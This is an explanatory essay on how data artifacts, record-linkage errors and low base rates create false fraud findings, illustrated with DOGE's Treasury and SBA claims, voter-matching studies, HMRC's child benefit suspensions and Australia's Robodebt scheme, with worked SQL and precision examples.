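A Treasury Account Symbol is a code for an account the federal government uses to spend or receive money. On February 17, 2025, DOGE posted that the field for this code had been optional for about $4.7 trillion in payments and was often left blank, making the payments almost impossible to trace. The post, quoted in Fox News' *Democrats questioned for resisting DOGE as US debt mounts*, called the code a "Treasury Access Symbol". Schenk (2025), in *Term 'Treasury Access Symbol' Did NOT Exist Before DOGE X Post*, found no earlier use of that name.

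The $4.7 trillion is the total of all payments for which the field was optional, including those for which agencies filled it in. An agency could also leave the field blank and still assign the payment to an account. In 2008, agencies did this once a month on a separate form, according to a Treasury memo, the Financial Management Service's *Secure Payment System (SPS) and Payment Automation Manager (PAM) File Formats* (2008). The memo announced that agencies would switch to giving the account when they made the payment. The Service's *Payment Automation Manager (PAM) Input File Specifications* (2012) still allowed a payment to have no account record, or several.

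DOGE still had a point about tracing payments, because monthly reporting can show how much an agency spent from each account without showing which account a particular payment came from. In *Day Fifteen of the Trump-Musk Treasury Payments Crisis of 2025*, a highly critical response to an earlier post by Musk, Tankus (2025) called it "simply false" that Treasury payments lacked an account code. That was too strong, since the 2012 specifications allowed some payment files to omit the code. But Tankus also correctly noted a narrower problem found by GAO, that auditors could not readily follow individual transactions through all the ledgers they affected. The Treasury now rejects payment files without a valid account code, according to the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This makes later audits easier, but the old blanks are not evidence that anyone stole money.

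Treasury systems also fill some blanks automatically. Under the 2012 specifications, the software stored a zero when certain number fields were empty. It read a blank debt-collection field as "yes", meaning the government could take money from the payment to cover a debt. Some agencies make their own payments and report them to the Treasury afterward. If they report late, the system puts the amounts in a default account until they correct the entry, according to the Fiscal Service's *Standard Reporting Format*. An auditor who didn't know this might suspect someone was hiding money there.

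### Loans listed to children

In March 2025, DOGE announced that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had issued 5,593 loans worth $312 million in 2020 and 2021 to borrowers aged 11 or younger. DOGE had also found 3,095 loans worth $333 million to borrowers over 115. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) added the two amounts and called the $645 million total "age-related fraud".

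The ages came from Social Security data, according to the Small Business Administration's *SBA Highlights Range of New Measures to Stop Fraud* (2025). An age looked up by Social Security number belongs to the person who holds the number, who may not be the person who applied. Applicants for the Paycheck Protection Program, one of the main pandemic loan programs, didn't have to give a birth date, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC). Someone reviewing an application without a birth date would not have seen that the borrower was supposedly nine years old.

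DOGE accepted that a child can sometimes legally be part of a business arrangement, but thought this highly unlikely here. Fox News' *Trump clarifies Musks role with DOGE among Cabinet members* reported its reason, which was that none of the 5,593 loans had a name that matched the Social Security number. The mismatch does make a genuine child owner unlikely, but either theft or error could have caused it. A thief might have used a child's number, or an adult might have mistyped one digit and happened to enter a child's number. A business owner might also have entered the company's tax number, which also has nine digits, in the wrong box.

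Fraud probably accounts for a good part of the total. PRAC's *Some Applicants Used Potentially Stolen or Invalid SSNs to Receive Federal Funds* describes a check of more than 33 million pandemic loan applications, which picked out 2.7 million numbers that might be invalid or that Social Security might not have issued before June 2011. Many numbers issued after that date belong to children. PRAC eventually identified 69,000 questionable numbers used to obtain $5.4 billion in loans and grants. DOGE's loans to children may overlap with these, and if so, some of this fraud was not new either. But with so many applications, even rare typing mistakes would produce thousands of wrong numbers, some belonging to children.

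The loans to people over 115 have a similar range of explanations. The Social Security database still listed those borrowers as alive, so the missing death dates may have helped thieves use dead people's numbers. PRAC was more careful about deaths in its later work. Social Security told it that over 11,000 of 662,000 sampled records belonged to people who had since died, and PRAC left them out of its fraud estimate because some might have been alive when they applied.

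Investigators could sort the loans to children by comparing the number on each loan with the one on the applicant's tax return. If the two differ by one digit and the names match, the applicant probably mistyped the number. If the applicant has no tax records, identity theft becomes much more likely.

### Common artifacts and how to check them

The table gives one check for each kind of artifact. A failed check removes the most likely innocent explanation, but it doesn't prove fraud.

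| Artifact | How it arises innocently | What fraud it resembles | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Nobody reported a death to the agency | A relative collecting a dead person's benefits | Look for current payments in the payment file |
| Placeholder value | Staff enter an impossible date to label a record | A claim under an invented identity | Ask the agency whether the value is a label |
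| System default | Software stores a zero when a field arrives empty | A claimant falsely reporting no income | See what the claimant entered on the original form |
| Optional field | The agency records the information in another system | Someone hiding where money went | Find the matching entry in the other system |
| Reused code | An agency gives an old code a new meaning | Payments for a benefit the person never qualified for | Use the data dictionary from the date of the entry |
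| Value changed in conversion | New software puts a two-digit year in the wrong century | A claimant too old or too young to be real | Compare the entry with a copy from the old system |
| Duplicate record | Staff correct a payment entry by adding a second one | One person collecting the same benefit twice | Count the payments that reached the bank |

Conversion can affect codes as well as dates. The Treasury planned to phase out an older format for its account codes during 2025, according to the Fiscal Service's *String to Component TAS Reporting* (2025). An analyst who compares old and new codes as plain text could mistake one account for two. When agencies match databases, two strangers with the same placeholder birth date can look like one person.

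### An illustrative query

Suppose an agent is auditing a state's unemployment claims in April 2025. The tables and numbers here are invented. The agent starts by looking for claimants over 115:

```
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(amount)
FROM claims
WHERE birth_date < '1909-04-01';
```

The query returns 1,000 claims worth $5 million. If the agent stopped there, it might report 1,000 undetected frauds. Instead, it adds the table that holds each claim's current status and the table of payments:

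```
SELECT s.status,
       COUNT(DISTINCT c.claim_id) AS claims,
       SUM(p.amount) AS money_sent
FROM claims c
LEFT JOIN claim_status s
       ON s.claim_id = c.claim_id
LEFT JOIN payments p
       ON p.claim_id = c.claim_id
      AND p.sent_date <= CURRENT_DATE
WHERE c.birth_date < '1909-04-01'
GROUP BY s.status;
```

The condition on `sent_date` excludes held payments with a date such as 9/9/9999. The query counts distinct claims because one claim can have many weekly payments. The result might be:

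| Status | Claims | Money sent |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo claim, fraud already determined | 860 | $3.4 million |
| Held for identity check | 90 | None |
| No fraud decision | 50 | $0.2 million |

The state sent $3.6 million, not $5 million, and it already knew that $3.4 million of it had gone to impostors. The agent could ask how much of that money the state has recovered. Only 50 claims, worth $0.2 million, might be new fraud, and they could also be typing mistakes. The agent should flag those 50 so staff can compare the birth dates with the original applications.

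## Matching records across databases, and how many matches are false

Auditors can't tell from a benefits file alone who has died, moved abroad or taken a job, so they often compare it with death reports, travel records or payroll data. They first have to decide which entries in the two databases refer to the same person, a task statisticians call record linkage. A false match joins the records of different people and can make a living claimant look dead. A missed match leaves one person's records separate, so a death goes unnoticed or a real person seems not to exist.

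### How matching works

Exact matching links two records only if they agree on every field the software compares, such as name, birth date and Social Security number. As the Statistical Society of Canada points out, a single miscoded value can break a true link or create a false one. Matching with tolerances allows small differences. One version links records that agree on all but one or two fields. Another measures edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. "Ginnie" and "Jinnie" are one change apart, but so are "Joan" and "Jean", who are probably different people.

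Fixed rules like these are the most common in practice, according to Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*. Their weakness is that a simple count of matching fields treats every agreement as equally informative. Sharing a birth date is much stronger evidence than sharing a sex, and two records for a Xander are more likely to belong together than two for a John. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method that takes this into account. It uses two probabilities for each field:

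- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. Typing errors and name changes keep it below 1.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to different people.

If γ stands for the whole pattern of agreements and disagreements between two records, their match weight is:

```
W(γ) = log m(γ) − log u(γ)
```

If the fields are independent of one another, each contributes its own part of the total. An agreement adds log(m/u), and a disagreement adds log((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A missing value adds nothing in the version used in *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (2020), on the assumption that values go missing equally often in true and false pairs. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10:

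| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.00005 | 4.28 | −1.30 |
| Last name | 0.95 | 0.001 | 2.98 | −1.30 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.95 | −1.00 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.70 |

Suppose a death report and a Social Security record disagree only on the first name. The total weight is 4.28 + 2.98 − 1.00 + 0.30 = 6.56, so this pattern is about 3.6 million times as likely for two records of the same person as for records of two strangers. The number of false matches also depends on how many records the software searches. If the death report had no Social Security number and the software compared it with all 531 million records, about 13 strangers would show the same pattern by chance. A Social Security number avoids this by pointing to a single record.

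The method links pairs of records that score above an upper threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on the two error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review. Some pairs are hard even for a person to judge. Records of killings during El Salvador's civil war list Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and "Jiliam Rmaos" as dying on the same day in the same municipality, and the two names could refer to one man or to a father and son.

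Weights can work well even when identifiers are poor. Binette and Steorts describe a 1959 project that linked Canadian birth and marriage records without any ID number. It found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were false. But the weights are accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate them are. If thousands of records carry the same placeholder birth date, agreement on that date is almost no evidence of a match, and an analyst should treat the date as missing. Software also tends to save time by comparing only records that share something, such as a birth year. If one record has the wrong year, the software never compares it with its true match.

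### Death reports rejected over a spelling

SSA checks much of the data it receives from states, employers and prisons against the Numident, its master file of Social Security number holders. *Numident Verification Systems*, an August 2026 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, examined five systems that do this. The four with usable figures processed 13.9 billion transactions over five years and failed to match 1.3 billion, or 9 percent.

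The auditors found that some of the 1.3 billion failures came from small differences in how a name was written, but they couldn't tell how many. They also didn't check whether the 12.6 billion successful matches were right. The 9 percent failure rate is therefore not an error rate, and the audit gives no overall rate for false matches or missed matches. An AI agent could easily read the 1.3 billion failures as evidence of false identities on a huge scale.

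One of the systems handles death reports from the states. It rejected about 2 million of 17 million reports, and it doesn't alert staff to rejections. In one of the auditors' examples, it rejected a report in January 2023 because the first name was "Jinnie" and the Numident had "Ginnie". SSA's policy for employees who match records by hand would have allowed the difference. The payments continued, leading to an overpayment of about $46,908. Another report had the first and last names reversed, and that overpayment reached about $83,018.

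The names in these examples are fictitious, but the amounts seem to come from real cases. Although the auditors' disclaimer also covers the scenarios, they wrote that they referred both cases to SSA, which recorded the deaths and started trying to recover the money.

Missed matches can also cost living people money. An employer reported one man's 2022 wages under a partial name, and the system didn't credit them to him. SSA matched the wages in September 2025 and paid him and his wife about $1,900 that they should already have received. A different system couldn't match surnames of exactly seven characters. SSA employees knew about this defect by July 2015, but the agency still hadn't fixed it in August 2025. An analyst who didn't know about it might conclude that people named Johnson or Ramirez were unusually likely to give false details.

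The auditors examined 30 unmatched reports and found that more flexible rules could have matched all of them. They chose the 30 by judgment rather than at random, so the result doesn't generalize to the other 1.3 billion. A second test suggests that the chosen reports were unusually easy to match. SSA ran 300 unmatched wage reports, including 10 of the 30, through a more flexible program. The program matched four of those 10 but only three of the other 290, or about 1 percent. Even so, 1 percent of the 52 million unmatched wage reports would be about half a million.

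Looser rules would also produce more false matches. If SSA accepts a death report for the wrong person, it may stop a living person's benefits, so death reports arguably need stricter rules than wage reports. The auditors recommended that SSA weigh these risks for each of the five systems, none of which had a risk assessment.

### Coincidental matches

Strangers share names and birth dates more often than people tend to expect, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Among 1,000 people with the same name whose birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 days, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing a birth date, so about 23 pairs should match by coincidence.

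Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 records have the same placeholder date. Those 10 make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 matching pairs, about twice as many as chance produces in the whole group. If 100 records had that date, there would be 4,950 pairs.

In *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations*, Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017) counted 4,333 combinations of first and last name that were each shared by at least 1,000 registered US voters. To test the effect of missing part of the birth date, they built a file of more than 150 million voters in which no two people had the same name and full birth date, so every match would be false. When they removed the day of birth, 13.6 percent of voters matched someone else. When they also removed the month, 36.2 percent did.

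In *Seeing Double Voting* (2008), McDonald and Levitt used similar arithmetic to test claims of election fraud. They found 884 pairs of New Jersey vote records from the 2004 election with the same name and birth date. After allowing for coincidences, they estimated that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice.

Even that was probably too high. McDonald and Levitt assumed that birthdays were spread evenly within each year, and their model didn't allow for names going in and out of fashion, which bunches people with the same name into the same years. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, applied the older method to national records from 2012 and got about 200,000 double votes. Their own model, which allowed for name fashions and uneven birthdays, gave about 22,000 from the same records. They had already removed everyone with a birthday on the first of the month.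 Election officials sometimes use those dates as placeholders, and they appeared in 14 percent of vote records, when about 3 percent would be normal.

Some of the 22,000 may be clerical errors. People who move often leave an old registration behind, and a poll worker can mark it as used by mistake. A North Carolina legislator, Charles Jeter Jr., appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina. Goel and colleagues calculated that an error rate of 1.3 percent in recording votes would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. In Philadelphia, they found that the electronic file recorded a vote for 1 percent of the registrations that had none in the poll book.

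Goel and colleagues could also measure false matches directly. Under the Interstate Crosscheck Program, states compared their voter lists and flagged registrations with the same first name, last name and birth date. The researchers obtained Iowa's list for 2012. In 34,900 pairs, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number:

| Last four digits | Pairs of registrations | Pairs in which both registrations voted |
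|---|---|---|
| Same | 25,987 | 7 |
| Different | 8,913 | 1,476 |

About 74 percent of these pairs were probably one person registered twice. But among the pairs in which both registrations were used to vote, only 7 of 1,483, or 0.5 percent, were probably one person. The same matching rule performed much worse at finding double voters because many people leave an old registration behind when they move, while very few vote twice.

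Indiana told local officials to cancel a registration if another state had a later one with the same name and birth date. In the Iowa data, 2,542 pairs of registrations with the same digits had a vote only under the earlier one. Canceling those earlier registrations would have impeded more than 300 apparently legitimate votes for every double vote prevented. These figures leave out the roughly two-thirds of pairs for which at least one state lacked the digits, but those pairs would have to be very different to reverse such a lopsided ratio.

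### Travel records read as emigration

A match can join the right records and still mislead if one of the databases is incomplete. In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit payments to thousands of families because travel records suggested they had left the country. With some exceptions, claimants have to live in the UK. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after a family moves abroad without telling it.

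The Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. But airlines send passenger details before a flight, so someone who canceled a trip could appear to have left. A family that flew out and came back by ferry could appear never to have returned. Someone from Northern Ireland who came home through the Republic of Ireland could too, because no one records crossings of the land border.

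In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed claimants who still had a job in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC dropped this step in the main rollout because it had to use temporary staff, who couldn't do the check. The rollout also used five years of travel data instead of 12 months, a change HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period meant the checks could pick up claims for children born after the supposed absence.

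Between August and October 2025, HMRC sent letters to 23,794 child benefit claimants and suspended their payments at the same time. People who had traveled to most European countries got a 14-page form with 73 questions. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that by late July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed that about 14,400 of the claimants, or 61 percent, were eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. In mid-November 2025, HMRC still predicted in an internal document that around 64 percent of cases would be ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

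HMRC already had evidence that could have prevented many of these suspensions. A simpler payroll check, which it brought back that autumn, cleared 5,327 people, more than a third of those eventually found eligible.

The 61 percent could be too high or too low. HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had really moved. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible. The number classed as ineligible fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, as HMRC reconsidered some of its decisions.

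The exercise did find many wrong payments, and HMRC estimates that it saved about £60 million. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend payments. An AI agent with the same airline data would face the same gaps in it, and could send letters much faster.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, adding ferry and rail data and restoring the payroll check. It now gives people a month to reply before it suspends anything. According to Marks, almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants. That share may rise, because eligible claimants tended to clear their cases sooner in the first rollout.

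### Out-of-date citizenship fields

Some records were accurate when entered but are now out of date. Suppose a woman gets a Social Security card as a permanent resident in 1998 and becomes a citizen in 2006, but nobody updates her Social Security record. If an agent compares that record with a voter list, she will appear to be a noncitizen who voted in 2024. The agent has matched the right person, and both entries were accurate when made, but she committed no crime.

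In October 2026, the Social Security Administration announced that it had filled in missing citizenship information on about 25 million records, using data from the Department of Homeland Security. It was also correcting 8.5 million records with the wrong status, about 2 percent of the nearly 390 million in its file. Before the clean-up, an analyst who counted everyone not marked as a citizen would have included all the people whose citizenship information was missing.

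The announcement didn't include a count of people whom agencies had wrongly flagged or a breakdown of the 8.5 million, some of whom may have been noncitizens listed as citizens. But if even 1 percent were citizens listed as noncitizens, a search of the old file could have produced up to 85,000 false leads. The corrections depend on matching two agencies' records, which can introduce new errors, and the citizenship field will go out of date again as more people become citizens. An AI agent that uses the field needs to know when each entry was last updated.

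### Base rates and precision

Double voting is an extreme example of a general problem. When the thing an auditor is looking for is rare, even a good check can produce mostly false flags. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are fraudulent, depends on three numbers:

- The base rate, *b*, is the share of all cases checked that really are fraudulent.
- Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of fraudulent cases that the check flags.
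- The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of honest cases that it flags.

Of *N* records, *N × b* are fraudulent, and the check correctly flags *N × b × s* of them. The other *N × (1 − b)* are honest, and it wrongly flags *N × (1 − b) × f*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N* and gives:

```
precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)
```

Suppose an agent checks 10 million records, of which 0.2 percent are fraudulent. It catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest people:

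| | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Honest | 9,980,000 | 199,600 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 217,600 |

Of the 217,600 people flagged, 18,000 are fraudsters, so the precision is about 8 percent, and roughly 11 honest people get flagged for every fraudster caught. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the check as 98 percent accurate, because it classifies 98 percent of records correctly. Catching every fraudster would raise the precision only to about 9 percent. To reach 50 percent precision, the agent would have to cut the false positive rate from 2 percent to about 0.18 percent.

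A second check can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A check with the same error rates, run only on the 217,600 flagged records, would keep 16,200 of the fraudulent ones and 3,992 of the honest ones, for a precision of about 80 percent. HMRC's payroll check relied on this independence, since a canceled flight doesn't affect someone's payslips. A second query that used the same wrong birth date as the first would only repeat the error.

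In HMRC's pilot, the Home Office searched travel data for a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC investigated 4,183 of the matches, found 2,245 ineligible and cleared the other 1,938. The people cleared were only about 1 percent of the eligible claimants in the sample. But people wrongly claiming from abroad were also rare, so the travel data had a precision of just 54 percent.

### When low precision is acceptable

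Low precision can be acceptable if a flag leads only to a cheap and harmless check. In the example above, suppose an employee can compare each flagged case with payroll records for $20, without contacting the claimant. Checking all 217,600 cases would cost about $4.4 million, or $242 for each fraud found. If a typical fraud costs the program several thousand dollars, the agency should probably check them all, even though 92 percent of the flags are false.

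Binette and Steorts describe a 1968 rule by the statistician Benjamin Tepping: estimate the loss from each possible action if the match is true and if it is false, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Applied to fraud flags, the rule requires higher precision for actions that would do more harm to an innocent person. If wrongly stopping a payment does nine times as much harm as letting a wrong one continue, the agency should stop payments only when it is at least 90 percent sure. HMRC's pilot found that 61 percent of the claimants it contacted were ineligible, and HMRC treated this as support for suspending payments immediately. Under Tepping's rule, that makes sense only if wrongly suspending an eligible family's payments does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as continuing to pay an ineligible one.

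A check may also harm eligible claimants more than the agency expects. Before the rollout, HMRC expected them to face only a "small additional administrational burden". Even under the new process, it suspends payments if a claimant doesn't answer the first letter within a month, and it can end them after another month without a reply. The passenger data still include people who never traveled, so a family that misses both letters can lose its benefit because of a trip it booked and then canceled.

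## Robodebt: spreading annual income over fortnights

Comparing two records about the same person can give a false result if the records cover different periods. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared what welfare recipients had declared to the Department of Human Services (DHS) with what their employers had reported to the tax office. By law, a benefit depended on the person's earnings in each fortnight, so that people would get help in the fortnights when they earned little or nothing. The employers' figures covered longer periods, often a full financial year. Robodebt divided those figures evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and raised debts from the result.

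The main source on the scheme is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from the public inquiry led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes.

### From a tax record to a debt

The procedure changed somewhat over the years, but the Royal Commission described its main steps as follows:

1. DHS obtained the income that employers had reported for each recipient and compared it with what the recipient had declared.
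2. If the two disagreed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letter, to push people toward the website.
3. The person could confirm the employer's figure or enter different details.
4. If the person didn't reply, didn't explain the difference or confirmed the figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given.
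5. If the averaged earnings were too high for the benefit that DHS had paid in a fortnight, the system counted the excess benefit as a debt.
6. DHS could add a penalty of 10 percent, which it called a recovery fee.
7. DHS took repayments out of current benefits. It asked former recipients to agree to a repayment plan, and could send debt collectors or seize their tax refunds if they didn't.

Step 4 led to debts for people who cooperated. Someone who had earned nothing while on benefits could truthfully confirm their annual income and get a debt as a result, because the website didn't warn them that DHS would average the total over fortnights. The debt notice didn't explain the calculation either.

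The penalty had even less justification. To charge it lawfully, DHS needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, but its internal legal advice seems to have assumed that any debt produced by averaging showed such a failure.

The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, an error known in record linkage as a missed match, it could count the same wages twice and create a debt.

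### A debt of $5,850 that nobody owes

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. During the second half of the year, she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the taper). For earnings between $100 and $1,100, the rule is:

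```
benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (earnings − 100)
```

Below $100 she gets the full $500, and above $1,100 she gets nothing. She declares no earnings while on the benefit, which is true, and DHS pays her the right amount. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and averaging turns this into $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
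| Benefit paid | None | $500 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed under averaging | Not claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

Thirteen overpayments of $450 make a debt of $5,850, and a 10 percent penalty would raise it to $6,435. She owes nothing.

The annual total wasn't enough to work out what she owed. With earnings of $26,000 for the year, she could owe nothing, if she earned nothing in the fortnights she was on the benefit, or any amount up to the full $6,500 she received, if she secretly earned at least $1,100 in every one of them. An AI agent with only these two records could calculate that range, but it would need payslips or the dates of employment to calculate a debt.

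Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in court, had a similar year. She told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student payment. Averaging attributed some of her wages to the months when she was studying. Michigan's unemployment system spread people's wages in much the same way.

### When averaging gives the right answer

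Averaging is correct if the person earned the same amount every fortnight and the employer's dates match the period of work. In the example, the false debt wouldn't have arisen if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the system would have put $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

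Averaging can also give the right total for uneven earnings, but in fewer cases. Suppose someone on the benefit all year alternates between earning $300 and $700 a fortnight. The correct reductions are $100 and $300, and averaging gives $200 both times, so the totals agree if the agency offsets underpayments against overpayments. The totals no longer agree if earnings in some fortnights fall below the free area or rise past the point where the benefit reaches zero, because the taper doesn't apply in those fortnights.

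Averaging can also understate a real overpayment, which favors the recipient. If someone hid earnings of $1,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on the benefit, then spent the rest of the year off benefits and out of work, the true debt would be $5,850. Averaging would assign $500 to every fortnight and find a debt of only $2,600.

### How few recipients had steady earnings

Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analyzed government data for the Royal Commission covering 2010-11 to 2018-19. In an article on Austaxpolicy, he explained that the data covered five payments, which accounted for about 91 percent of the people under review between 2016 and 2019. Among recipients who had any income, very few had a stable income over the financial year:

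| Payment | Share with stable income |
|---|---|
| Youth payments | Less than 3 percent |
| Newstart (unemployment) and Austudy | About 5 percent |
| Parenting payments | 5 to 10 percent |

These shares don't give an error rate for the debts, because someone with irregular earnings could have under-reported them, and a small variation might hardly change the benefit. But of the people with variable income, more than 90 percent had periods when it differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 percent had periods when it differed by over $200. With the taper in the example, a $200 difference in earnings changes the benefit by up to $100.

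Many people also received benefits for only part of the year, as Amato did. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015-16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year.

DHS could have known much of this before it started. National statistics for 2014 showed that about 53 percent of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods, and Whiteford noted that such figures had barely changed since 2008. Governments had also amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, where averaging worked worst.

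### What changed from earlier practice

DHS had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. It selected about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient agreed that it reflected their actual earnings.

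According to the Royal Commission, the main change under Robodebt was that tax data became the primary source on a person's earnings. DHS could raise a debt from that data without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Staff had previously treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt they no longer investigated in most cases, and DHS treated the discrepancy as a debt unless the recipient could produce evidence against it.

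Payslips were hard to produce because the reviews went back about five years, and DHS's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. Others never saw the letter, because DHS wrote to former recipients at whatever address or online account it had on file.

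DHS had clear warning of this from the 2015 pilots, in which only about 40 percent of people made contact. The Royal Commission observed that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 percent of reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The actual share was higher. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online version of the scheme.

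The savings depended on removing staff from the process. The government expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, or about 14 times the old annual rate. A discrepancy isn't necessarily an overpayment, but officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of them must mean as many debts. The 20,000 files that staff had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

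### The legal warnings

A second department, the Department of Social Services (DSS), was responsible for social security policy. In late 2014, its lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that, according to DSS, the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

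The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they were preparing that proposal. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson of DSS for misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.

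Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because the tribunal decided that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. DHS corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else, without seeking a higher ruling. Few outsiders could notice the pattern because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in draft advice that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. DSS never had the draft finalized or acted on it.

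Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced a decision. In the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS then recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person earned a consistent fortnightly income over periods exactly matching those the employer had declared.

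The government settled the second case, Amato's, in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Shortly before the settlement was formalised, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

### The government's defense

When many news stories about false debts appeared during the 2016-17 holiday season, ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system hadn't really changed. In 2017, DSS also obtained new in-house legal advice that DHS could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given a chance to provide information and hadn't done so. Officials later described averaging as the best available evidence.

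This argument has some merit, because an agency that drops every case in which the recipient ignores a letter lets dishonest claimants avoid a debt by not replying. But a missing reply doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and DHS had legal powers to get that information from employers, which it had used routinely before Robodebt. Averaging was cheaper but produced weaker evidence, and DHS used it in 76 percent of cases, too many for a last resort. The 2017 advice cited no legislation or case law to support its view.

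Comparing tax and welfare data was an old practice, but raising debts automatically from averaged tax data was new, so the claim that nothing had changed was also wrong.

From April 2017, ministers and officials also cited the Ombudsman's report against almost every critic. The Ombudsman had investigated the scheme and concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. The Ombudsman had seen the 2014 warning, but DSS explained that DHS had since changed the process so that recipients could correct the tax data, which made legislation unnecessary. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue, since the opportunity to correct the data had been part of the plan all along.

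### Refunds, settlements and what people receive now

The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

Some of the 433,000 people with unlawfully calculated debts had been overpaid and did owe money. The settlement has a category for those whose debts, when DHS recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered. The judgment doesn't give the number of people in this category.

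The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them. Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a class action claim for the return of the money. The government then announced that it would refund what people had paid and cancel the unpaid debts. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, it also settled the class action for about $112 million.

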